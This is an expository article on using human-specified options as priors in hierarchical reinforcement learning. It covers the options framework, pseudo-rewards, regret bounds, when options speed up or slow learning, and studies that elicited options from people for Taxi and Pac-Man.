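# Using high-level human-specified options as expert priors in reinforcement learning

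## Options, and how human knowledge enters them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act well in an environment, such as a game or a robot's workspace. Options let the agent choose longer stretches of behaviour, such as "get the key" or "dock with the charger", instead of picking every movement separately. People often know which stretches are useful long before the agent could learn this. They can provide that knowledge in several forms, which differ in how much they leave the agent to learn.

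### The learning problem

At each time step the agent observes a state, meaning the situation it is in, and takes a primitive action, the smallest action the environment accepts, such as one step or one motor command. It then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. If the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and the agent wants the policy that collects the most reward. Later rewards count for less: a discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the quantity to maximise is

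r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the eighth step is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, at the start. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first in state s. An agent that knew the Q values for optimal behaviour could take the action with the highest Q every time.

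Those values are hard to learn. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. But until the agent finds its first reward, no action looks better than any other, so it acts at random. Suppose the only reward is for opening a locked door. The agent must make four exact moves to reach the key and four more to open the door, with four moves to choose from at each step, and any mistake ends the attempt. One sequence in 4⁸ = 65,536 works, so the agent needs about 65,536 attempts, on average, to see its first reward. If the route were twice as long, it would need more than four billion.

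*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes the same point with a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the attempt. The number of attempts before the first success grows exponentially with the chain's length. Still, random exploration works well on plenty of problems, and Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) worked out when in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their worst-case bound on the number of attempts ε-greedy exploration needs grows like (A/ε)ᴴ, for A actions and H steps. The number can be far smaller if some better policy always lies close to the agent's current one, because a few random deviations will then find it. The locked door problem has no such policy nearby, since seven correct moves out of eight earn nothing.

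Language models run into the same obstacle. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find paths in star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never produced a correct path at first, and neither plain reinforcement learning nor three methods designed for sparse rewards changed that. It began to succeed when the training data also included graphs with five branches of five nodes. Adding graphs with only two branches did not help, apparently because the model learned to check two branches and stop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar failure in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real software bugs: only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and it gained no new ability to fix bugs. When every attempt at a problem scores zero, the learning algorithm has no differences between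 attempts to learn from. Neither experiment used options, but options are meant to ease this problem.

### What an option is

The standard definition comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, and the survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), *Discovering Temporal Structure*, still builds on it. An option has three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the agent may choose the option;
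- a low-level policy π, the rule that chooses primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

For "open the door", the start set contains the states in which a door is present. The low-level policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. Because the agent can choose an option only in its start set, a policy for docking a robot with its charger need only cover states in which the charger is in sight. An option may also have a time limit, so that a failed attempt does not run forever.

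A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose among primitive actions and longer options together, and the rule it uses to choose is called the high-level policy.

### Learning to choose among options

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that every decision takes one time step, but one option may last four steps and the next eleven. A decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process becomes one when the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end. Given the state in which an option starts, the environment's dynamics together with π and β determine its expected reward and the probability that it will end in each state after each number of steps. Earlier events make no difference, and this is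 enough for the learning methods and convergence proofs for semi-Markov decision processes to apply.

One of those methods is a version of Q-learning, which updates its estimates from experience. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s, and the option stops k steps later in state s′. The update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where r is the discounted reward collected while the option ran, the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and α is a step size that sets how far the estimate moves. The sum r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) is the target. The only real change from ordinary Q-learning is the exponent k.

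Suppose γ = 0.9 and "get the key" runs for k = 4 steps without any reward. In the state where it stops, the best available option has an estimated value of 1. The target is then 0 + 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656. If the old estimate was 0 and α is 1/8, the new one is 0.082, and repeated updates will bring it close to 0.656. An eight-step route to the same state would have a target of 0.430, so the agent has to record how long each option took. If every step gave a reward of −0.1, r would be −0.344 and the four-step target would drop to 0.312.

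The update carries value back over four steps at once, whereas one-step Q-learning over primitive actions, a form of flat learning, would typically need four attempts. The larger gain is in exploration. Suppose the agent at the locked door has four options of four steps each, including "get the key" and "open the door". It now needs only two correct choices in a row, each from four options, and choosing at random achieves this once in 16 tries on average.

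That number assumes that the agent has the right options and that they work, as they did in a test by Sutton and colleagues. Their agent moved through a grid of four rooms, and each move went in the wrong direction a third of the time. They gave it eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. The agent reached its goal much sooner with these options than without them, even on its first attempt. This advantage lasted for the whole experiment when the goal was an exit. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent that had only the exit options did worse in the long run than one that also had primitive actions, because it could reach the goal only by chance on its way to an exit. The update converges to the hierarchical optimum, the best result possible with the given options, which may be worse than the best result overall.

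### Pseudo-reward

In the rooms experiment, the low-level policies were provided in advance. If the agent has to learn them, the task reward helps little at first. An agent practising "get the key", for example, receives no task reward when it succeeds, because the door is still shut. The usual fix is to add a pseudo-reward, separate from the task reward, for reaching the option's subgoal (the condition the option should bring about). Klissarov and colleagues call this an "option reward".

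*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes MAXQ, a method from 1998 for splitting a task into subtasks. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each way of ending, typically 0 for successful endings and a negative number for the others. In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger and take them to a destination. The subtask "Get" succeeds when the passenger is in the taxi, whatever the destination. Sutton and colleagues used similar rewards when they had their agent learn the exit options for itself, giving 1 for reaching the right exit and 0 for leaving the room any other way.

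Adding the pseudo-reward to the task reward can stop the agent from completing the task. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 every time the agent picks up the key, and the agent can also put the key down. At γ = 0.9, picking it up every second step forever is worth about 5.3, while opening the door is worth 1, so the agent would never open the door. MAXQ avoids this by keeping the pseudo-reward separate from the real reward. According to *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016), the pseudo-reward serves only to learn the subtask's own policy and does not count towards the subtask's value. So only real reward affects whether the agent chooses "get the key" as part of a larger task. The designer still has to guess how good each possible ending of a subtask is, and Dietterich concedes that this can be hard.

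### What a person can supply

An expert prior is human knowledge that shapes what the agent tries before it has evidence of its own. It need not be a probability distribution, although *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats options as part of one. A person can supply the whole option, only its start and end, only the order of the subgoals, or only a preference among options.

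To supply the whole option, a person specifies the start set, the low-level policy and the termination condition. If the policy is a program written in advance, the option is a code skill. The agent then has to learn only when to use it, and the figure of 16 tries applies. This is a strong prior about how to act, since the agent will fetch the key the way the person thought best even if there is a shorter route. Dietterich calls writing complete policies a difficult programming task in real-world problems. A programmer can instead leave part of the policy for the agent to learn. In the hierarchies of abstract machines that Parr and Russell introduced in the late 1990s, the program might require the agent to carry an object to a door but let it learn which object to pick up.

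Someone who knows what should happen but not how can specify only an option's start and end conditions. *Exploring with Sticky Mittens* (Dutta, Sridhar et al., 2022) calls this an option template. It is a prior about which situations are worth reaching, and the agent has to learn how to reach them. In the locked-door example, suppose one pseudo-reward marks reaching the key and another marks opening the door. Random search then needs about 4⁴ = 256 tries to reach the key for the first time. Once the agent can fetch the key reliably, it needs about 256 more to open the door. The total is roughly 500 tries instead of 65,536, without anyone having to work out the route.

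A human can supply even less. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave their agent only an ordered list of names for each task, such as "get wood" followed by a visit to the right workshop. The agent received no definitions of the names and no pseudo-reward. It learned one low-level policy per name, including when to stop. This structural prior specifies each task's parts and their order, and that parts with the same name in different tasks are the same behaviour.

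Such a list does not help the agent search when there is only one task. An agent told "get the key, open the door" must still find all eight moves before it receives any reward. The list helps when tasks share parts. If a second task rewards getting the key alone, the agent can learn that part in about 256 tries and reuse it in the door task. Andreas and colleagues relied on this, training on the tasks with the shortest lists first and moving on to longer ones once the agent did well. On their hardest tasks, which had four or five parts, an agent that started from random behaviour and had no list almost never found the reward.

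A preference, by contrast, takes a set of options as given and changes only how the agent chooses among them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) lets people describe in ordinary language which subtasks they want and in what order. A language model turns the description into an extra reward for the high-level policy. This reward can depend on the previous option as well as on the current state and the next option, so it can express "do this after that", which a reward that depends only on the state and the primitive action may be unable to do. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) instead leaves the rewards unchanged and uses human advice to bias the agent's exploration. If such advice made the agent pick the right option half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the agent would open the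 door once in four tries instead of once in 16.

These two ways of using a preference have different effects when the person is wrong. A bias in exploration is a prior in the full sense. It affects what the agent tries first, and if it fades as the agent gathers evidence, a bad hint only slows learning. An extra reward changes what the agent is maximising, so however much experience the agent gathers, it will keep giving up some task reward to satisfy the preference whenever the extra reward outweighs the loss. That is fine if the person cares about the order for its own sake, as the people Qian and colleagues have in mind do. If the order was only a guess about what works, it should be used to guide exploration instead.

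## Deciding whether specified options will speed up learning

A person with some options in mind can estimate whether they will help before writing any of them. Good options shorten the agent's learning time. But they may rule out the best behaviour, and then the agent loses a little reward on every step for as long as it keeps to them. Whether the faster learning outweighs the lost reward depends largely on how long the agent will run.

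### Two kinds of loss

Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected over some number of steps, minus the reward the agent actually collected. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, proved that for an agent with a fixed set of options it splits into two parts:

total regret = regret of learning to choose among the options + T × (ρ* − ρ*ₒ)

Here T is the number of primitive steps so far, ρ* is the best average reward per step that any policy can earn, and ρ*ₒ is the best average attainable with the options. Fruit and Lazaric use undiscounted average reward. The learning regret grows ever more slowly as the agent learns which options to choose. The other term grows linearly with T, because experience cannot let the agent do what its options exclude. It is zero only if the hierarchical optimum equals the overall optimum.

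Suppose the learning regret has levelled off at 100 for an agent with options and at 1,000 for flat learning, and the options reduce reward by 0.01 per step. After 10,000 steps, the agent with options has a total regret of 200, compared with 1,000 for flat learning. The totals are equal at 90,000 steps, and after that flat learning has the lower regret. After a million steps, the totals are 10,100 with options and 1,000 without. At one step per second, 90,000 steps take 25 hours, so these options would suit a robot that has to work for an afternoon but not one that has to work for a year.

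When rewards are rare, flat learning can have a far larger learning regret than that. At the locked door, the best policy earns 1 every eight steps, or 0.125 per step. A flat agent needs about 65,536 attempts to succeed once. Most attempts end after a move or two, so this takes about 87,000 steps, by which time its regret is about 10,900. Suppose a second agent has four options that each take five steps instead of four, because the person who specified them knew only a slightly longer route. It succeeds after about 100 steps, with a regret of about 13, and then loses 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025 per step. Even if both agents did as well as they could after their first success, the flat agent would need about 440,000 steps to catch up.

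This comparison leaves out expert cost, and it assumes that the agent never departs from its options, which would end the permanent loss.

The decomposition holds for any learning algorithm, and it still guides the design of new ones. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, which studies the dungeon game NetHack. An earlier method, Scalable Option Learning, trains one option for each reward that the designer writes down, such as a reward for finding better armour or for eating. Matthews and colleagues instead let the high-level policy choose a weighted mixture of the rewards, so five rewards yield a large range of behaviours and fewer behaviours are ruled out. This gives the high-level policy more to learn, so they accepted slower learning in return for a smaller permanent loss. Their agent did worse than the alternatives at first, overtook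 them after about 5 billion steps, and was clearly ahead at 40 billion.

### When options make learning cheaper

The learning regret is harder to estimate in advance, but there are upper bounds on it. Fruit and Lazaric compared UCRL, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable model of the environment that fits its data, with a version of it that chooses among options. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

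flat learning: D S √(A T)

learning with options: (Dₒ √S + T_max) √(S O n)

for S states, A primitive actions, O options and n options run in T steps. T_max is the longest time an option can take. D is the diameter, the average number of steps that the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Dₒ is the same quantity when the agent can use only its options.

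Options help here because n is smaller than T: the agent makes fewer decisions. They hurt if they make some states harder to reach, so that Dₒ exceeds D. Suppose the options do not exclude the best policy, there are no more options than primitive actions, and every option has a maximum duration. In the long run, the bound for options is then the lower one if

(Dₒ √S + T_max) / (D √(S τ)) ≤ 1

where τ is the average duration of the shortest option. If the options leave the diameter unchanged, it is enough that every option lasts more than four steps on average. If they double it, they need more than nine. (Both figures assume that T_max is at most D√S, which is usually a generous limit.) A comparison of upper bounds is not a proof that one method will beat the other, though Fruit and Lazaric argue that these two bounds are about equally loose because they come from similar proofs.

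Their own example is a square grid, d squares on a side, with options that move the agent left, right, up or down for up to m steps. An option is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from one to m. On a large grid, the ratio of the two bounds is at most about

(1 + 2m²/d) √(2/(m + 1))

With d = 400, this is 0.62 for m = 8, 0.93 for m = 20 and 1.40 for m = 30, so moderately long options help but very long ones hurt. The regret Fruit and Lazaric measured likewise fell as the options got longer, reached a minimum, and then rose above the regret of learning without options.

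How the options stop also matters. If each one moves the agent exactly m steps, the agent can still reach the target as fast as before, so there is no permanent loss. But it may have no direct way to reach the next square, and the diameter can grow by a factor of 1 + m², in which case no value of m satisfies the condition. Someone writing options should therefore check how the agent gets to nearby states, and not only whether it can still reach the goal. If options have no maximum duration, their bound also eventually becomes worse than the flat one. Fruit and Lazaric could not tell whether this is a real weakness or a by-product of their proof, but limiting how long each option can run avoids the issue.

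For tasks with fixed-length episodes, *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) gives a regret bound that depends on the options' average duration. If options last τ̄ steps on average, an episode of H steps takes about H/τ̄ decisions, so a 100-step episode with ten-step options takes ten decisions.

A year later, the same researchers found a tighter bound in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (Drappo, Restelli and Metelli, 2024). When the low-level policies are ready-made, regret relative to flat learning scales as √(Od/(AH)), where d is the number of decisions per episode. With four options, four actions and ten decisions in 100 steps, this is about 0.32. With 40 options it is 1, so the options no longer help. By this measure, ten-step options speed up learning as long as there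 are fewer than ten times as many of them as there are primitive actions.

### When the agent must also learn the options

These results assume that the options already work. With option templates, the agent also has to learn the low-level policies, so it is less obvious that a hierarchy speeds up learning.

Drappo and colleagues (2023) analysed an agent that first learns each option separately and then learns the task with those options fixed. They found that this can beat flat learning, but only up to a certain number of episodes. The agent stops improving its options after the first phase, so any flaws in them remain, while a flat agent keeps improving. The limit is higher if each option involves only a small part of the task.

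Their 2024 algorithm avoids this by alternating. It learns the high-level policy with the low-level policies fixed, then the reverse, and doubles the length of the phases each time. Its regret relative to the best that flat learning can guarantee is at most about

C₁ √(Od/(AH)) + C₂ √(Oα³)

where α is the longest option's share of the episode. C₁ and C₂ measure how rarely the agent's current policies visit the states that matter, and they are at least 1. Setting both to 1 gives the most favourable case. Take ten options, four actions and 100 steps. If every option lasts ten steps, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If every option lasts 50 steps, it is 0.22 + 1.12 = 1.34. The high-level problem has become easier, with only two decisions per episode, but each option is now nearly as hard to learn as the whole task.

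If the current policies never reach the key, C₁ or C₂ can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing. This is a serious weakness because people most want options for this kind of task.

Both analyses also assume that the best way to carry out an option on its own is the best way within the whole task. This holds for a taxi, since the best route between two points does not depend on what the passenger does next. It fails if the quickest way to fetch a key drains the battery the robot needs to open the door.

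*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, July 2026) presents HBPI-UCRL, an algorithm that learns both levels at once. It needs a task with repeated structure. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a building of identical rooms, some of which contain treasure. The high-level state is the room, the low-level state is the agent's position in the room and any treasure left there, and each option should take the agent to a particular exit. A move has the same effect in every room, and the designer tells the algorithm how the rooms connect.

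The difficulty is that the high-level policy has to plan with options whose behaviour is still changing. Jonsson and colleagues identify two conditions under which this works. Take any low-level policy for an option, and let g be the amount by which its expected pseudo-reward falls short of the best possible. Then, from every starting state:

- its probabilities of ending in each state must differ from those of a best policy by at most 2g in total;
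- the task reward it collects on the way must differ from a best policy's by at most g.

A low-level policy that is nearly right must therefore have nearly the right consequences for the rest of the task. Plausible designs can break these conditions. Suppose an option earns a pseudo-reward of 1 at the left exit and 0.99 at the right one. A policy that always goes right falls short by only 0.01, so the conditions allow its end-state probabilities to differ from the optimal policy's by at most 0.02 in total. They differ by 2, the maximum, and if the high-level policy relies on the option ending at the left exit, the agent will always be in the wrong place.

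Another failure occurs when the agent cannot always reach the exit. If the best policy reaches it 90% of the time and another policy 89% of the time, the shortfall is again 0.01. But the agent earns no pseudo-reward after failing, whatever it does, so one policy may wait by the exit while the other wanders off, and their end states can differ by up to 0.22. The second condition fails when the room contains treasure that does not affect the pseudo-reward, because two policies can be equally good at reaching the exit while only one collects the treasure.

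In every example known to meet the conditions, the best low-level policy ends in a single state with certainty. A designer who wants the guarantee should therefore reward one end state per option, choose one that the agent can always reach, and include in the pseudo-reward any task reward the agent earns along the way.

With the conditions met, Jonsson and colleagues bound the number of episodes needed to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the hierarchical optimum. Let there be G high-level states, S low-level states and A actions, and let an episode consist of N options of h steps each. When high confidence is required, and leaving out logarithms, the bounds are:

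| | HBPI-UCRL | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| General rewards | S A N⁴ h⁶ / ε² | G S A N⁴ h⁴ / ε² |
| Sparse rewards | S A N² h² / ε² | G S A N² h² / ε² |

"Sparse" means that the agent can earn at most 1 in total per episode, and at most 1 in pseudo-reward per option. The hierarchical bound is then lower by a factor of G, so with 100 rooms it is a hundredth as many episodes. It is lower because the rooms share their dynamics, so what the agent learns about a move in one corner of one room applies to that corner in all 100. The flat algorithm has to learn about every position in every room separately. The high-level problem needs no additional data, because the agent can calculate where an option will lead from what it knows about single moves.

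With general rewards, the gain is only G/h². For 100 rooms (G = 100), five-step options (h = 5) give a fourfold gain, and ten-step options give none.

The options do not account for all of this large saving. The designer built the knowledge that the rooms were alike into the hierarchical algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, but not into the flat one. A flat algorithm with the same information could also pool its data across rooms. In addition, the flat algorithm searches for the best policy overall, while HBPI-UCRL searches only for the best policy that uses the given options.

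Jonsson and colleagues tested the algorithms on buildings of three-by-three rooms without treasure. The number of episodes HBPI-UCRL needed to certify its answer grew with the square root of the number of rooms, more slowly than the bound. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 11 × 11 rooms. In small buildings, the hierarchical algorithm found a good policy sooner than the flat one but took longer to certify its answer.

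### What the high-level map must get right

A designer often starts with a map of the task, such as a list of rooms and the moves between them, and writes one option for each move. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, December 2025) gives the conditions such a map must satisfy. The map groups states into blocks and specifies, for each abstract move, how likely the agent is to reach each neighbouring block, discounted for the time this takes, and how much reward it collects on the way.

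The map is realizable if, for every abstract move, a single option does about as well as the map specifies from every state in which the agent can enter the block. Suppose two doors lead from the hall into the kitchen, and the garden is 11 steps from one and 21 from the other. At γ = 0.95, the discounted chance of reaching the garden is 0.57 from the near door and 0.34 from the far one. A map value of 0.6 is roughly right for the near door but much too high for the far one. The map can take account of which block the agent came from, but that does not help here because both doors open from the hall. The designer would have to divide the kitchen or accept a larger error.

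The map must also be optimistic, meaning that for anything an option can achieve, some abstract move on the map is at least as good. Without this requirement, a map on which nothing ever succeeds would count as realizable, since any option can match it.

If both requirements hold, an agent that follows the best route on the map, using the matching options, will do nearly as well as the best policy overall, though small errors add up. If the chances of reaching each block are exact but every option may collect up to 0.1 less reward than the map specifies, the total loss can reach 0.1/(1 − γ), or 2 when γ = 0.95.

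Such a map shortens the planning problem only if two further conditions hold: the agent stays in each block for a while, and rewards are infrequent. If some option can leave a block in a single step, the map must discount each move as heavily as the original task discounts each step. If an option earns the maximum reward on every step, the map can't shorten the problem at all, even if that option lasts a long time.

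The learning algorithm that Cipollone and colleagues built on this can correct rewards that are too high in the expert's abstract model, but it cannot change how the model groups states, so the expert has to get the grouping right.

### Evidence that options can slow learning

The classic negative results come from *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008), which used a four-room grid much like the one on which Sutton and colleagues had found a clear advantage for options. After 20 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, one agent received four options, each leading to a doorway. It learned their low-level policies by experience replay, which means applying the learning update again to stored experience. This agent then improved much faster than one that continued with Q-learning. But an agent without options that replayed its experience the same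 number of times also improved much faster, so the whole gain in this experiment came from the replay.

Jong and colleagues then gave an agent the four correct subgoals from the start and had it learn the low-level policies alongside the task, but it did far worse than plain Q-learning. They traced this to odd exploration early in training rather than to the changing low-level policies. Sutton and colleagues' agent had started with options that already worked. Having the right subgoals is evidently not enough if the agent has to explore using options it has not yet learned.

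Later work with neural networks found a similar problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) describes an agent whose options stop when they reach their goal or run out of time. A higher time limit should let the agent act in longer stretches, but raising it beyond a certain point made the agent worse at using its options, because long options can make the problem harder for an agent that has not learned anything yet.

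*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, September 2026) casts doubt on some of the evidence for options. Researchers have often reported that option-critic, a well-known method that learns its own options from the task reward, does better with more options. Liu and Jing repeated this on a four-room grid, where going from one option to eight cut the average number of steps to the goal from 963 to 117. They then forced every option to stop after a single step, so that it was no longer an extended behaviour, and got almost the same improvement, from 963 to 123.

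The low-level policies hardly explored. In about 60% of states, a typical option had settled on an action that no optimal policy would take. Extra options helped because they were less likely to all be wrong in the same state. When Liu and Jing made the agents take some random actions during training, a single option needed only 37 steps, while eight options needed 85.

Option-critic learns its own options, so this result is not evidence against good options written by a person. It does show the need for a fair comparison, in which the flat agent has experience replay and proper exploration. It is worth trying that agent before crediting options with an improvement, or before writing any.

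The NetHack experiments also suggest that options help mainly by improving exploration. Matthews and colleagues found that changing how far ahead their high-level policy looked made little difference to its results, so better long-term planning probably does not explain why it beat flat learning. They also found that Scalable Option Learning performed worse as they added options, even though the new options were sensible things to do in the game.

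Calculating the best set of options is hard, even for a planner that already knows how the environment works. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies such a planner, which repeatedly updates the value of every state. Finding the smallest set of options that lets it finish within a given number of passes is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP. An option that leads from some state to the goal speeds up planning for a group of states around that state, and covering all the states with as few groups as possible is a classic hard problem.

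Approximation only partly helps. In tasks without randomness, a fast algorithm can get within a factor of the optimum that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, but with randomness the guarantee is hardly better than for using every candidate option. Even these algorithms take more computation than solving the original task. These results concern planning, and Jinnai and colleagues note that options that are good for planning may not be good for learning. But nobody has an easy method for choosing options for learning either, and the 2025 algorithm of Cipollone and colleagues still relies on the designer to choose the blocks.

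Some tasks may have no good set of options. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) showed that, in deterministic tasks with sparse rewards, skills help less when the solutions are less compressible, meaning that they contain fewer repeated patterns that would allow a shorter description.

### A checklist

Someone considering a set of options can ask four questions before writing them:

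1. Do the same subproblems come up repeatedly? Count the places or tasks in which the agent could reuse each option. If the answer is one, as with a single locked door, pooling data saves nothing, and the options have to earn their keep by making the first success easier to find.
2. Are both levels short? For a task of 100 steps, options of about ten steps are a better starting point than options of 50, which are almost as hard to learn as the task, or of two, which leave 50 decisions to make.
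3. Are there few options? If they already work, the number of options per primitive action should be well below the average number of steps an option lasts. If the agent has to learn them, there should be fewer still.
4. Is the excluded value small? Estimate how much reward per step the agent would lose by keeping to the options, and multiply by the number of steps it will run. The result should be smaller than the learning regret that the options save.

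## Getting options from people and from language models

The person who knows a task well is often not the person who programs the agent. A taxi driver knows that a trip means picking someone up and dropping them off, but has probably never thought about start sets or termination conditions. The designer has to decide what to ask the driver, and that choice determines how much work remains afterwards.

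### What to ask for

The simplest thing to ask a person or language model for is a list of subtasks. Each subtask's name, such as "get the key", roughly specifies a subgoal. Someone still has to define where the agent may start the option and exactly when it has finished, and the agent has to learn the rest.

If the person also demonstrates each subtask, the recording supplies most of this missing information. The states they pass through show where the option can run, their actions show what it should do there, and the last state shows where it ends. But they have to control the agent one primitive action at a time, which is easy in a video game but can be awkward with a robot arm.

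They could instead do the whole task as they usually would, without naming anything. A person or a program then has to cut a recording of this into pieces. People seem to do this consistently. *Learning Options through Human Interaction* (Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz, 2011) cites psychological research in which adults largely agreed on how to divide up a continuous activity, such as someone cleaning a kitchen.

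People can use ordinary language to express wishes that the other methods handle badly, such as "keep away from the stool when you're carrying an egg". But they have to think of each wish in advance, and something has to translate it into a form that affects learning.

### Options that people gave for Taxi and Pac-Man

Subramanian and colleagues recruited ten volunteers on their campus. Each played either Dietterich's taxi game or Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids two ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a power pellet. The buttons in both games produced primitive actions. Once the volunteers were used to these buttons, the researchers asked them for new ones that would make winning "easier and faster", at most three for Taxi and four for Pac-Man.

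All the Pac-Man players asked for "go to the closest food", "avoid ghost" and "go to the nearest power pellet", and 40% also wanted "eat the ghost". In Taxi, 60% asked for "go to passenger and pickup" and 60% for "go to destination and dropoff". Another 40% wanted separate buttons for driving and picking up, and 20% wanted a button for moving away from obstacles. The Taxi players broadly agreed on where to divide the task, but some wanted finer divisions than others. The percentages fit five players per game.

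Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people break tasks down in ways that fit the options framework. Their question almost guaranteed this conclusion, because anyone asked for a better button will describe something longer than a single move. The agreement between players is more informative, but it comes from very few people.

"Avoid ghost" is an awkward option because it has no natural end. The researchers found that "avoid ghost" and "go to the closest food" rarely ran to completion, since the agent had to keep switching between them to stay alive. When asked for subtasks, people will evidently also name things they want the agent to account for throughout, and the designer has to invent a stopping rule for these or handle them some other way.

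Six of the volunteers then taught the agent the options that most of the other four had suggested, two for Taxi and three for Pac-Man. For each option, the volunteer first answered yes-or-no questions about which features of the game it depended on. "Go to passenger and pickup", for example, depends on where the passenger is. The volunteer then demonstrated the option from randomly chosen starting states, and the program trained three decision trees on the demonstrations, one each for the start set, the low-level policy and the termination condition. The program kept prompting for demonstrations until the learned policy earned about as much reward as the human and the other two trees predicted well on held-out examples. Accuracy reached an acceptable level after about 40 demonstrations, which took 20 minutes at most.

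For comparison, the researchers used an automatic method from 2002 that looks for bottlenecks, meaning states that the agent passes through often when it performs a range of related tasks. In Taxi it produced nine options: four for collecting a passenger from each possible location, four for delivering one to each destination, and one for driving to the centre of the grid. A planning algorithm then computed the best policy for each set of actions:

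| | Taxi: seconds | Taxi: average reward | Pac-Man: seconds | Pac-Man: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 17.45 | −2.294 | 600 | 1,890 |
| Options from people | 10.45 | −4.294 | 60.45 | 1,790 |
| Automatic options | 25.75 | −4.311 | 120.47 | 1,442 |

In Pac-Man, the human options cut the computing time to a tenth and lost about 5% of the reward, while the automatic ones lost 24%. The results were less impressive in Taxi, where the human options were faster than the alternatives but earned almost the same reward as the automatic options and clearly less than primitive actions. The automatic options took almost 50% longer than primitive actions in Taxi, so Subramanian and colleagues' statement that they were faster holds only for Pac-Man.

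These times are for planning. When the agent used Q-learning in Taxi, it learned faster with the human options than with the automatic ones.

The human options probably did well because there were so few of them. One "go to passenger and pickup" option replaced four automatic ones, because the volunteers had told the program that the passenger's location mattered, which let it treat all four trips as the same kind. An automatic method that could merge its own options might have performed much closer to the human ones, so we can't conclude much from this result about how people would compare with newer discovery methods. The result does suggest that it is worth asking people about features, because a list of option names doesn't include that information.

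The volunteers' options also reflected what they cared about. The set for Pac-Man left out eating ghosts, even though eating them earns points, and the researchers suggest that the players cared more about survival than score. The set was therefore incomplete by the game's own reward, but if the players' priorities should take precedence, the reward may need correcting instead.

### Options from recorded games

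*Learning Options from Demonstrations* (Tamassia, Zambetta and colleagues, 2017) required even less of the expert, who only had to play Pac-Man. The program works backwards through a recorded game, starting with the final state as the player's goal. At each earlier state, it computes the best move towards the current goal. If the player made that move, the goal stays the same. If not, the program takes the next state to be the player's goal for the moves leading up to it.

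Suppose someone walking to an exit turns aside to pick up a coin. Every move after picking up the coin is on the best route to the exit, but the move onto the coin's square is not, so that square becomes a goal.

The rule can miss the first subtask most people would name. If the program's model of the environment includes the fact that a door needs a key, the best route to the open door already includes fetching the key. Fetching it is therefore no surprise, so the program would not list it as a goal.

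The experts were two programs, which played 1,000 games each, and two of the researchers, who played 30 games each. One program kept its distance from ghosts and the other hunted them when it could. From each expert's games, Tamassia and colleagues took the four most common kinds of goal and made an option for each. Q-learning agents received these options alongside the primitive actions. Another agent received four options based on suggestions that Subramanian and colleagues collected. Each agent trained for 3,000 games, and the researchers repeated this 200 times.

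During learning, the agent with the 2011 options scored higher than the agents with options from recorded games. Afterwards, with learning and exploration switched off, it scored 0.66 to 1.47 standard deviations lower than they did, depending on the expert. Tamassia and colleagues attribute most of the differences between agents to how many ghosts they ate. Since every agent could also use primitive actions, none of the options ruled out better play, and the gap presumably reflects what each agent had time to learn.

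This is only a partial comparison of the two ways of asking people. Tamassia and colleagues wrote the policies for the 2011 options by hand, so they tested the subtasks the volunteers had named, not the behaviour the volunteers had taught. The only human players were two researchers, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary users. The experts' skill did not seem to predict how well the agents that learned from them would do, which should encourage anyone who can't recruit top players.

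The extracted goals are also hard to read. A common one for the aggressive program was a state with no power pellets left and no frightened ghosts, which a person would call "eat the ghosts". An expert asked to approve a list of such goals would need them put into ordinary language.

### Whether people form options themselves

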